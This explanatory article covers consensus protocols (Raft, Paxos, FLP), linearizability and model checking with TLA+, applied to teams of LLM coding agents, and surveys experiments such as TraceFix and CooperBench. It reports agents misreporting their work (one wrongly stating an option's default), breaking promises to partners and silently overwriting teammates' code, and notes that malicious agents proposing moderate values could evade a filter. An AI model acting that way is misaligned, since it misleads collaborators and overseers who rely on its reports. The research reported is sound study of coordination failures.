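Leslie Lamport's Paxos was long the standard consensus protocol, but it is notoriously hard to understand. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) proposed Raft as an equally efficient alternative. Of 43 students who learned both, 33 answered questions about Raft better than questions about Paxos.

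Each Raft server keeps a log of commands and applies them in order. The commands are deterministic, so servers with the same log reach the same state. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. Suppose five servers, S1 to S5, hold a lock table, and S1 is the leader in term 3. A network failure then cuts S1 and S2 off from the other three.

1. S3, S4 and S5 no longer receive S1's regular messages. Each has a timer set to a random length, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds. S3's timer runs out first, so S3 starts term 4, votes for itself and asks the others for votes.
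2. A server votes only once per term, and it refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. S4 and S5 vote for S3, which becomes leader with three votes out of five.
3. Agent B asks for the deployment lock. S3 adds "deployment lock to agent B" to its log and sends the entry to the others, along with the position and term of the entry before it.
4. S4 and S5 check that their logs contain that previous entry, then store the new one. If a log differed, S3 would go back to the last point of agreement and replace everything after it.
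5. Three servers now hold the entry, so it is committed. S3 applies it and tells agent B that it has the lock.

Meanwhile S1 still acts as leader. If agent A asks it for the same lock, S1 can store the entry only on itself and S2, so it never commits the entry or grants the lock. When the network recovers, S1 receives a message with term 4 and steps down, and S3 overwrites its uncommitted entry. Term numbers protect the log from an old leader much as fencing tokens protect a file from an old lock holder. (Agents still need fencing tokens for their own late writes.)

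Every later leader will have agent B's lock in its log. A new leader needs three votes, and at least one must come from a server that has the committed entry. That server refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The more up-to-date log is the one whose last entry has the higher term, or the longer log if the terms are equal.

A new leader cannot treat an entry from an earlier term as committed just because three servers store it. A server whose last entry has a later term could still win an election and overwrite it. The leader therefore has to commit an entry from its own term first, which also commits everything before it.

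### Why no protocol can always finish

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may stop. They assumed that the network eventually delivers every message exactly once, but that machines have no synchronized clocks or timeouts, so a machine cannot tell whether another has crashed or is just slow.

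In the proof, a state is open if the protocol could still reach either of two decisions. The proof shows that some starting state is open, and that from any open state the system can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still be in an open state. Repeating this delivers every message without producing a decision.

Such a run requires extremely unlucky timing, and Fischer and colleagues noted that the theorem doesn't rule out practical solutions. *Odontoceti* (2025), which presents a newer consensus protocol, describes the two usual remedies, randomness and timeouts. Raft uses both. A timeout may lead servers to replace a leader that is only slow, but this just delays progress, because the voting rules keep the log correct whatever the timing. Several servers could also start elections at the same time and split the votes repeatedly, but the random timers make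 a long series of split votes very unlikely.

*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a blog post by kirancodes, applies the theorem to teams of coding agents. Agents may read a message arbitrarily late because they finish reasoning first, and they sometimes crash, for example by killing their own process. From this, kirancodes concludes that more capable models can't escape the limit. That is correct, but the theorem rules out only a guarantee, and a team can still use timeouts, as Raft does. In the same post, kirancodes suggests letting agents check whether their teammates' processes are still running, although a running process may be stuck.

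### Linearizability and serializability

If S1 answered a read of the lock from its own copy, it could report that the lock was free after agent B had received the lock. Raft leaders therefore need to confirm with a majority that they are still the leader before they answer a read.

The guarantee at issue is linearizability, which *Wait-Free Synchronization* (Herlihy, 1991) defines as each operation appearing to take effect instantaneously at some point between its start and its response. If one operation ends before another begins, the first operation's effect must therefore be visible to the second.

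Serializability concerns whole transactions and requires the result to match running them one at a time, in any order. If S1 reports the lock as free, the result is serializable because it matches a run in which the question came before the grant, but it isn't linearizable because the question actually came afterwards. Conversely, the two deposits in the first example can lose an update even if each read and write is linearizable, because linearizability doesn't group a read with the write that depends on it. Strict serializability combines the two and requires a serial order of transactions that is consistent with real time.

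A replicated log therefore doesn't make agents' work serializable by itself. It gives locks and version checks a reliable place to run.

### What it takes to settle a winner

Herlihy asked which operations on shared data let several programs agree on a winner without waiting for each other. "Without waiting" means that each program finishes in a finite number of its own steps, even if the others stop. An operation's consensus number is the largest number of programs that can agree this way using that operation and plain reads and writes.

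| Operation | Consensus number |
|---|---|
| Plain reads and writes | 1 |
| Test-and-set, swap, fetch-and-add | 2 |
| Compare-and-swap | unlimited |

Compare-and-swap, also called compare-and-set, is the operation behind version checks. Each program tries to change an empty field to its own name. Only the first attempt succeeds, and every program can then read the winner's name. Test-and-set raises a flag and returns its previous value, which is enough for a losing program to identify the winner when there are only two programs, but not when there are three, because either of the other two could have come first.

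Plain reads and writes fail even for two programs. Suppose agents A and B had a method that worked. Since it always finishes, it must reach a point where either could still win but the next step decides: if A moves next, A wins, and if B moves next, B wins. There are three cases:

- If one of the steps is a read, say A's, it leaves no trace in the shared data. B can continue alone exactly as if A had not moved, and B wins. But A's step was supposed to make A win.
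- If both steps are writes to different items, doing them in either order leaves the same state, so the order can't determine the winner.
- If both steps are writes to the same item, B's write erases A's. B then continues as if A had never moved, and B wins again.

Each case contradicts the assumption, so no such method exists.

Agents that claim tasks by writing notes in a shared file often have only plain reads and writes. Suppose agents A and B both read that task 12 is free. A writes its name, reads the file again, finds its name and starts work. B then writes its own name over A's, checks in the same way and also starts. More careful instructions, a second check or a fixed pause like the one in CodeCRDT can't remove the problem entirely.

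The theorem doesn't rule out every method. Agents can build a lock from plain reads and writes if they are willing to wait, but an agent that crashes at the wrong moment then blocks the others. Randomized methods can also work, but they have no fixed limit on the number of steps. Giving agents a claim tool that uses compare-and-set is much simpler. Creating a directory with an agreed name also works, since a losing agent only has to know that it lost. An append-only file works too, if the system adds each line atomically and never removes one. Each agent adds its claim and then reads the file, and the first claim for each task wins. An ordinary editing tool that rewrites the whole file doesn't provide these guarantees.

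Shared notes that only record facts are easier to handle. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, discusses a travel-planning experiment in which agents added what they learned to a shared notebook. With the notebook and an orchestrator, 25% of plans passed, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn points out that, by the CALM theorem, such a notebook needs no coordination because agents only add entries.

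### Agents that talk until they agree

Papers on agent teams often use "consensus" to mean a different process, in which several agents answer a question, compare their reasoning and revise until most of them give the same answer. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange reasoning, the first agent changes its answer to 13, which makes 13 the majority answer. In Raft, by contrast, a committed entry never changes, but it can be a wrong answer, because Raft only ensures that the copies match.

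How often agents change their answers depends on the model. On 100 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 answers after seeing other agents' answers, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one. Ruan and colleagues therefore use ordinary software to count the answers and stop the discussion only when agreement has lasted long enough. This cut average response times by a factor of 1.2 to 20 compared with other methods, mostly by not waiting for slow agents, and kept accuracy within 2.5%.

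### Experiments with a consensus game

Three experiments tested whether agents could reach agreement by exchanging messages in rounds, without software to settle the matter.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a reason, saw the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number and it was one of their starting numbers.

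Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning the agents that some might be malicious, when none were, lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures were timeouts. When one disruptive agent was added to eight honest ones, the success rate dropped sharply, again mainly because the group never finished.

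*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents that could talk only to their neighbors in a network could all agree on 0 or 1. The stronger models almost always succeeded in networks of 4 to 16 agents. They also did well at electing a single leader. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded at this every time, but Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded in 19% of runs. With 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell to near zero on every task.

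In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a number game with 15 honest agents and added malicious ones that tried to prevent the group from agreeing. In some runs, ordinary software removed the *B* highest and *B* lowest proposed numbers before the honest agents saw them, where *B* was the number of malicious agents.

| Experiment | Model | Malicious agents | Agreement | With filter |
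|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0 | 15.8% | – |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 0 | 67.4% | – |
| Grötschla and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 69% | – |
| Grötschla and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 100% | – |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 80% | – |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 30% | 100% |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 27% | 97% |

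(The figures for Anand and Pappas combine 30 runs at three settings of the model's randomness.)

The results conflict less than they seem to. Agreeing on 0 or 1 is easier than agreeing on one of 51 numbers, and in AgentsNet any common answer counted. The Qwen and Llama models are small, and even the strongest models in AgentsNet date from 2025, so the low rates may not apply to current models.

Without faulty agents, the number game can be solved by having everyone adopt the lowest number from the first round. A few lines of code would do this successfully every time, whereas the agents had to find a common rule while already negotiating. The filter's success shows how much a fixed rule helps. When Anand and Pappas set it to remove six numbers from each end although no agent was malicious, agreement rose from 60% to 100% in ten runs, probably because every agent then saw a few similar numbers.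 When there were malicious agents, however, they were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker proposing moderate numbers could evade the filter.

### Should agents run the protocol themselves?

None of these experiments asked agents to follow Raft or Paxos, so they don't show that a capable model couldn't. But there is little to gain from trying. Raft's guarantee assumes that a server never votes twice in a term and never forgets an entry it has confirmed. An agent that follows such rules in 99% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps, and a single double vote can produce two leaders. Agents are also slower than ordinary servers. If each message takes several minutes of inference, election timeouts must be even longer, and everyone has to wait that long when a leader crashes.

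Voting on answers is a better use of agents, provided that software counts the votes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's mistakes like crashes, so it uses 2*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* wrong answers. This works with a trusted counter because the *f* + 1 correct answers still form a majority. The larger number, 3*f* + 1, is necessary when the members have to count the votes themselves and a faulty member may send each of them a different answer. But copies of one model may make the same mistake, so the number of wrong answers can easily exceed *f*.

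Agents can call a service that runs consensus in ordinary code to manage locks, claims and the order of writes. S-Bus, for example, has a replicated version, and its checks survived the loss of the leader in all 30 of Khan's trials. However, the leader doesn't wait for the other servers to store its record of what agents have read, which Khan reports leaves a gap of about 5 milliseconds. If the leader fails in that gap, the record may be lost, and a later check could miss a stale read.

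Agents may be more useful for designing such protocols. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a library of known techniques, a modular code base and tools for machine-checked proofs. In about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199, it designed and implemented a new protocol and proved that the design was safe, though not that it always makes progress. The protocol's average response times were lower than those of the fastest existing protocol for each workload, by 12.2% when half of the operations were writes and by 33.3% when 5% were. A general coding agent without this support achieved only marginal gains, and many of the protocol versions it produced stopped working even though a majority of servers had survived. Ordinary servers run the finished protocol without calling a language model.

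## Model checking of coordination protocols

The coding agent that designed a new consensus protocol also had to prove it safe, which takes a lot of work even with good tools. Model checking is an easier way to find design errors. Someone writes a small model of the protocol and a rule it must never break, and a program called a model checker explores every state the model can reach. If a state breaks the rule, the checker reports the steps that led to it.

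### Why tests miss races

Suppose two agents each add 1 to a counter that starts at 0. Each reads the counter and later writes back the value it read plus one. Since each agent reads before it writes, the four steps can run in 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 orders. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the counter ends at 2. In the other four, both agents read 0 before either writes, so both write 1 and the counter loses an update.

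With *n* agents there are (2*n*)!/2^*n* possible orders. Only the *n*! orders that run the agents one after another give the right result.

| Agents | Possible orders | Correct orders | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 90 | 6 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 2,520 | 24 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 113,400 | 120 | 0.1% |

A test can miss the fault even when many orders cause it, because the orders aren't equally likely. If a test replaces the language model with a stand-in that answers at once, one agent will usually finish before the other starts, and the test passes. In larger protocols, a failure may also require several unlikely events in a particular order. If a failure occurs in one run out of a thousand, 100 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it.

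*REINS* (2026) notes that even huge numbers of runs with random disturbances struggle to expose concurrency bugs in conventional multithreaded programs. Controlled concurrency testing chooses which thread runs next, so a tester can deliberately explore different orders and repeat one that fails. A tool layer could test agents the same way by delaying selected tool calls. A real program still has far too many orders to try them all, but a model can include only the steps that matter, which leaves fewer orders to check.

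### A model of two agents

Leslie Lamport, who devised Paxos, also created TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. PlusCal is a notation closer to ordinary code, which software translates into TLA+. TLC is the most widely used model checker for both. *2-Process Algorithm*, part of Lamport's online tutorial, also starts with two processes that each add 1 to a variable. In PlusCal, the two agents look like this:

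```
--algorithm Counter {
  variable counter = 0;
  process (Agent \in {"A", "B"})
    variable seen = 0;
  {
    read:   seen := counter;
    write:  counter := seen + 1;
  }
}
```

Each label, such as `read`, marks the start of a step. TLC treats everything up to the next label as atomic and tries every order of the steps. The model needs no clock, because five minutes of inference between a read and a write is represented as a gap in which the other agent may act.

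The rule is that the counter must be 2 once both agents have finished:

```
AllCounted == (pc["A"] = "Done" /\ pc["B"] = "Done") => counter = 2
```

Here `pc` holds the label of each agent's next step, `/\` means "and", and `=>` means "implies". TLC finds that the rule can fail, and returns a counterexample:

| Step | Counter | Value A has seen | Value B has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | – |
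| A reads | 0 | 0 | – |
| B reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The six orders pass through only 13 distinct states, because different orders often lead to the same state. All four faulty orders, for example, end in the state in the last row. A checker that records which states it has visited therefore does much less work than one that tries each order separately.

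To repair the protocol, the write can become a compare-and-set:

```
    write:  if (counter = seen) { counter := seen + 1 }
            else { goto read };
```

B's write now fails, so B reads again, finds 1 and writes 2. Comparing values is enough here because the counter never returns to an earlier value. The repaired model has the same reachable states as before except the one with the lost update, which leaves 12.

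If the real tool compares and writes in two separate steps, the model needs two labels, and TLC would find the lost update again.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property states that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness* distinguishes them by how much of a run is needed to show a violation. A finite part of a run is enough to show that it broke a safety property, but showing that it broke a liveness property requires the whole run, which may be infinite.

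"No update is ever lost" is a safety property. "The agents never deadlock" is also a safety property, because a deadlock is a single state in which no agent can continue. "Every agent eventually saves its work" is a liveness property. A protocol needs both kinds, since one that blocks every write would never lose an update even though no agent could save its work.

A checker can show an infinite run as a loop. In the livelock over tabs and spaces, for example, the file keeps returning to an earlier state.

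Lamport gives an example with a lock that any waiting process may take when it is free. TLC confirms that two processes never hold the lock at once and that, whenever some process is waiting, one eventually gets it. But it finds an endless run in which one process waits forever while others repeatedly take and release the lock. Whether this can happen depends on the fairness assumption. Weak fairness requires a process to take a step eventually if the step stays possible. This doesn't guarantee that the waiting process gets the lock, because its step becomes impossible each time another process takes it. Strong fairness also covers a step that keeps becoming possible again, so every waiting process eventually gets the lock. A lock service can justify assuming strong fairness by serving agents in the order they asked.

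A liveness property requires that something eventually happen but sets no deadline. "Every agent saves its work within ten minutes" would be a safety property, because ten minutes of a run would be enough to show a violation. Lamport thinks exact timing is rarely worth modelling and suggests treating a timeout as an event that can occur at any moment. A model built this way would let a lease expire between any two steps, so TLC could find the late write that a fencing token is meant to stop.

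*μACP* (2026) proposes a message protocol for agents with limited resources. It used TLC to verify the liveness property that messages to working agents eventually arrive, given some assumptions about network delays.

### State explosion and bounds

The number of states grows very quickly as a model gains agents, locks or messages, a problem known as state explosion. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) modelled the dining philosophers problem with three, five and seven agents. The models had 336, about 17,000 and about 867,000 states, so each additional agent multiplied the number by about seven.

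A checker can save work by treating states as the same if they differ only in which agent is which. In the example with the counter, this reduces the 13 states to 8. But most systems have no natural limit on their size, so the modeller has to set one. Learn TLA+'s *Conceptual Overview* gives the example of a bank model limited to three accounts with up to 10 dollars each and two transfers of up to 10 dollars.

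A successful check applies only within the bounds of the model, such as the number of agents. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a model of three agents sharing one document, which had about 2,400 states. Its author believes that the protocol's rules also hold for ten agents but does not claim this without a check.

A proof can cover any number of agents. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can write such proofs for TLA+ models. The coding agents can first test a conjecture with a model checker. If it is false, the counterexample shows what they need to change before they spend time on a proof.

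### TraceFix: repairing a protocol from counterexamples

Designing a correct protocol is hard, but checking one is mechanical. TraceFix, the system built by Xia and colleagues, has a language model do the designing and TLC do the checking. It starts from a description of the task in ordinary language:

1. The language model lists the agents, their locks and other shared resources, and the channels through which they may send each other messages.
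2. It writes a PlusCal process for each agent. Where an agent will have to make a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft or request changes, the process allows either choice.
3. TLC looks for a state in which two agents hold the same lock or no agent can continue. It also checks that, once all the agents have finished, every lock is free and every message has been read.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the steps that led to it and revises the processes. TLC then checks them again.

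Because TLC explores both choices in step 2, nobody has to predict what an agent will decide. The protocol has to work either way.

In one of the hardest tasks, seven agents produced a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps, which came about as follows:

1. The data analyst handles one request from each researcher and finishes.
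2. The reviewer asks researcher D to revise a section.
3. Researcher D sends the analyst a new request and waits for a reply that never comes.
4. The reviewer waits for researcher D's new version, and the editor waits for the reviewer.

These agents wait in a chain that ends at an agent that has already finished, rather than in a circle, but TLC reports any state in which unfinished agents can't continue. The language model's first repair made the analyst keep accepting requests until every researcher had reported that it was done. A second repair fixed a similar fault in the reviewer, which had stopped after a fixed number of approvals. TLC then explored 7.7 million states in 45 seconds and found no violation.

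Xia and colleagues tried TraceFix on 48 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 designing the protocols. Thirty protocols (62.5%) passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Protocols for 14 of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with 4 of the 16 for hard tasks. Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repairs. In seven cases, an agent had committed to waiting for one message before checking which had arrived. In six, an agent that others relied on had finished too early.

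All nine tasks that used only locks passed on the first attempt, including the dining philosophers with seven agents. Opus 4.6 wrote one lock order for all the agents in advance, whereas the agents tested by Hasan and BusiReddyGari had to coordinate as they reached for the forks, and often deadlocked.

Five of the repairs were needed because TLC ran out of time. For these, the language model allowed fewer waiting messages or simplified how agents retry, so the successful check covered less of the original task. Xia and colleagues also rechecked the five hard tasks with the most channels, raising the limit from three waiting messages per channel to five and then seven. Four tasks passed at every limit. The fifth ran past its five minutes even with a limit of three messages, so its earlier pass presumably relied on a smaller limit or a simpler model.

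### How the protocols performed with real agents

Xia and colleagues then had agents carry out the tasks in simulation, under four arrangements:

- **Monitor:** the agents' instructions contain the verified protocol. Software rejects any message or lock request that isn't on the protocol's list of allowed operations.
- **Instructions only:** the agents get instructions derived from the protocol, but nothing checks their operations against the list.
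- **Mediator:** software manages all locks and messages for the agents.
- **Chat room:** the agents coordinate only by talking, without locks or a protocol.

With two language models, up to two injected faults and three repetitions, this came to 3,456 runs. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs meeting every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
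|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Instructions only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat room | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but completed fewer tasks than the monitor, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. In the chat room, 61.2% of tool calls ran into a resource that another agent was using.

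With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two arrangements. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol for the smaller drop. But in the instructions-only arrangement, the instructions were also derived from that protocol, so enforcement seems the better explanation.

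A separate test measured the effect of verification more directly. For 15 tasks, agents worked under the same monitor with either a protocol that had passed TLC or one that had failed. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failed protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the verified ones. The average share of objectives met was 72.6% with the failed protocols and 82.1% with the verified ones. These gains apply only to tasks where the first draft of the protocol is faulty, because checking a correct draft changes nothing.

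In one of the 15 tasks, TLC found a deadlock that never occurred in nine test runs. Under the protocol that failed verification, a developer agent could hold the repository lock while waiting for the build server, and another agent could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. Without injected faults, the agents met every objective. With two faults, they met only 70.8%, compared with 100% under the verified protocol.

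One of the two main reasons verified protocols still failed is that the monitor checks whether an operation is on the list, but not whether it is the agent's next step. An agent can therefore take its locks in a different order from the one TLC checked and cause a deadlock. Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remained under the monitor to these changes in order. They suggest recording each agent's position in the protocol so that the monitor can also enforce the order.

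The other reason is that TraceFix doesn't check liveness, so a verified protocol can still allow livelock or starvation. Xia and colleagues left this check out because a valid protocol may run forever, for example if a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft. TLC could still check a conditional liveness property, for example that all the agents finish if the reviewer eventually approves.

### From a checked design to running code

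Even if every agent follows the protocol, the software underneath may differ from the model. S-Bus, the server that rejects writes based on outdated reads, has unusually thorough checks of its design. TLC explored all 20,763,484 states of a model with three agents and three documents and found no violation. For four agents, Khan completed the check only for a reduced model with 2.8 million states. Khan also proved the main rules for any number of agents, but left one basic mathematical assumption unproved.

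These results apply to the design of S-Bus. Khan relies on tests, not a proof, to show that the Rust code matches the model. The model also assumes that the server records an agent's reads in the right order, but HTTP/2 can reorder requests.

In a separate model of S-Bus running on three servers, TLC reproduced the known failure in which a new leader lacks the old leader's record of reads. Khan estimates that this would happen at most about once in six years of a single agent's running time.

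The rule being checked may also be too weak. S-Bus's rules compare version numbers, so they hold even if the documents contradict each other. Khan withdrew an earlier lemma about stale reads because it was vacuous, so its proof guaranteed nothing.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, use coding agents to narrow the gap between model and code:

1. The agents read a system's code, documents and bug reports, then write a TLA+ model and the rules it should keep.
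2. They add logging to the real program, run it, and check that the model allows every recorded run. If it doesn't, they correct the model or the logging.
3. TLC searches the model for violations.
4. For each violation, the agents write a test that forces the real program through the same steps, mainly by adding pauses.

Agents sometimes loosen a model too much to make it match a system's recorded runs. One agent modelling the database Kudu let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model then matched the recorded run, but it also allowed a delayed message to delete a committed entry. The model checker TLC caught this by checking the model against a basic rule of Raft, the consensus protocol Kudu uses.

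Cheng and colleagues found 249 bugs in 48 systems, including MongoDB and etcd, and 207 of the bugs were new. They have reported 89, and developers have confirmed 68. One was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler since 2021. The median counterexample had nine steps, which suggests that small models can reveal many serious bugs, although the search is also more likely to find short counterexamples. A tool layer is ordinary code too, so the same method should work on a server like S-Bus. The method can still miss a mismatch that no recorded run reveals.

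In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) also replayed counterexamples on real software. They modelled five agent protocols, including MCP, and ran 42 tests on existing implementations, but their rules concern security rather than races.

### Workflows that cannot deadlock

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) avoid repeated checking and repair. A developer writes one workflow for the whole team, and software called ZipperGen derives a separate program for each agent. Bollig and colleagues proved that these programs can't deadlock and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean 4.

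In one example, a planner decides whether a plan needs review. If it does, a reviewer and an executor work on it at the same time and both report to an orchestrator, which expects the review first. If the orchestrator took whichever message arrived first, it might receive the executor's result before the review and get stuck. In ZipperGen, every decision belongs to one agent, whose program sends its choice of branch to the others. The orchestrator therefore knows whether to wait for a review. For loops, the deciding agent's program signals whether there will be another round, which would have kept TraceFix's data analyst from finishing too early.

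Ordinary code handles the messages and calls a language model only for particular actions, so the model can't change the order of the steps. A language model can also write the workflow at runtime, and the guarantee still holds if the workflow is valid.

The guarantee covers only messages between agents. ZipperGen doesn't track what each tool call reads or changes, so if two agents' tool calls edit the same file at once, one can still overwrite the other's work. The workflow can run one call after the other, but its author has to notice that they conflict.

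## What agents do when they notice each other's changes

The systems described so far rely on software to stop agents from interfering with each other. Many teams of agents have only a shared repository and perhaps a way to send messages, so an agent that finds another's changes has to decide for itself what to do about them.

### Two features in one program

*CooperBench*, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford and the software company SAP, tests how well two coding agents manage with messages alone. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features that are meant to work together but require changes to overlapping code. In 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict. A run goes as follows:

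1. Each agent gets the description of one feature and its own copy of the repository. It can't see the other agent's description or files.
2. The agents work at the same time, for up to 100 actions each, and can message each other whenever they like.
3. Git merges the two results. If that fails, software tries keeping both agents' lines, and then a small language model clears up trivial conflicts such as differences in formatting.
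4. The run succeeds if the merged program passes the hidden tests for both features.

For comparison, a single agent implemented both features. GPT-5 succeeded in 48% of tasks alone and 28% in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 26%, and MiniMax-M2's from 36% to 14%. The drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Larger groups did even worse. On a set of 46 tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three agents 46.5% and four agents 30.0%. Some decline would be expected even if coordination got no harder, because each extra agent presumably adds another feature that has to pass. If each feature had the same independent chance of passing, the two-agent rate would imply an 83% chance per feature, and therefore success rates of 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so coordination seems to have become harder as well.

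### What the messages achieved

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise any model's success rate. With GPT-5, a plain Git merge was enough in 20.4% of runs with messages and 13.9% of runs without them. After the automatic clean-up, both figures were 27.9%, so the messages had mainly prevented conflicts that simple software could resolve.

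Early and specific messages worked best. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents also mentioned more line numbers and file names in runs without conflicts. However, these details only establish where each agent will edit, so agents may still not know what the others will write there.

In one failed run, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups items by an attribute in Jinja, a template library. The first agent's option, case_sensitive, had to be off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and agreed on who would edit which lines. The second agent included both options in its version to avoid a merge conflict, and it reported that case_sensitive was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy.

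The researchers examined 50 failed runs by hand. They attributed 42% of the failures to agents that had been told their partner's plan but acted as if that work didn't exist. Broken promises accounted for 32%, and poor communication, such as unanswered questions, for 26%. In one run, an agent wrote a pattern for recognizing a type of identifier and warned its partner not to copy it. The partner replied that it would include the pattern in its own branch anyway. The merged program kept the partner's copy, which lacked the required curly braces and failed the tests.

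In Muku's tests, by contrast, a message giving the exact data format prevented every failure, but a researcher chose the content of that message. The agents in *CooperBench* had to decide for themselves what their partner needed to know, and they often chose the wrong details. They also couldn't check each other's claims, because they worked on separate copies. The paper suggests having agents paste the exact function signature into a message instead of just reporting that the work is done. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) says that better prompts won't solve the problem and recommends training models to cooperate.

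The tasks can still be solved when the work is split. The later conference version of *CooperBench* reports that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10.

### A newer model and a lead agent

A follow-up report from the benchmark's project, CooperBench (2026), repeated the comparison in May with GPT-5.5 and let the two agents share a Git repository. It also tested a team in which a lead agent implemented its own feature, then merged the other agent's work and reran the tests.

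Some of the failures in all these experiments are due to flaws in the benchmark. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be flawed, mostly because the hidden tests required something that the descriptions left open or contradicted. For example, one description named an option "compress", but the test used "compression". The table includes results for GPT-5.5 on the other 469 tasks and for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of those.

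| Model | Tasks | One agent | Two equal agents | Lead and member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | all | 48% | 28% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | all | 47% | 26% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | all | 56% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 469 sound tasks | 66% | 59% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 sound tasks | 55% | 28% | – |

The gap in success rate between one agent and two shrank from 20 percentage points with GPT-5 to 5 points with GPT-5.5. The newer model may not account for all of the improvement, because its agents could also fetch each other's work through Git. With Opus 4.6, two agents still succeeded only half as often as one.

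Seeing each other's changes also led to a new kind of failure, much like a lost update. In 32% of GPT-5.5's pairs, each agent pulled the other's work, and both ended up with identical code that contained one feature and had lost the other.

The lead solved this by producing one combined version, but merging took time. The median task took 4 minutes 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent. Having a lead was not enough on its own. When CooperBench removed the team's shared task list, successes fell from 31 of 50 to 20 of 48, and without the shared notepad they fell to 15 of 46. *Inside an Agent Team*, a study of 1,902 runs by coding teams, likewise found that naming one agent as coordinator did not reliably improve success.

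In a different approach, Du and colleagues had two equal agents propose working rules and used software to enforce the ones the agents adopted. A rule might require current test results before a merge. On the 47 tasks with Opus 4.6, these pairs succeeded 28 times, compared with 13 for ordinary pairs and 26 for a single agent. The rules may not explain the whole gain over ordinary pairs, because the system also made both agents submit one version that they had merged and reviewed. The pairs with enforced rules did not clearly outperform a single agent.

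### When agents choose their own tasks

The agents in these experiments at least knew which feature was theirs. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams whose tasks the researchers assigned with teams that divided the work themselves. Up to five agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, worked on 20 small programming tasks.

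Agents that chose their own tasks edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's work, replaced files that a teammate had written earlier, and started tasks before finishing their prerequisites. Their runs had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the tasks.

They were also slow. Amdahl's law sets an upper limit on what a team can gain. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *n* agents can be at most

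1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

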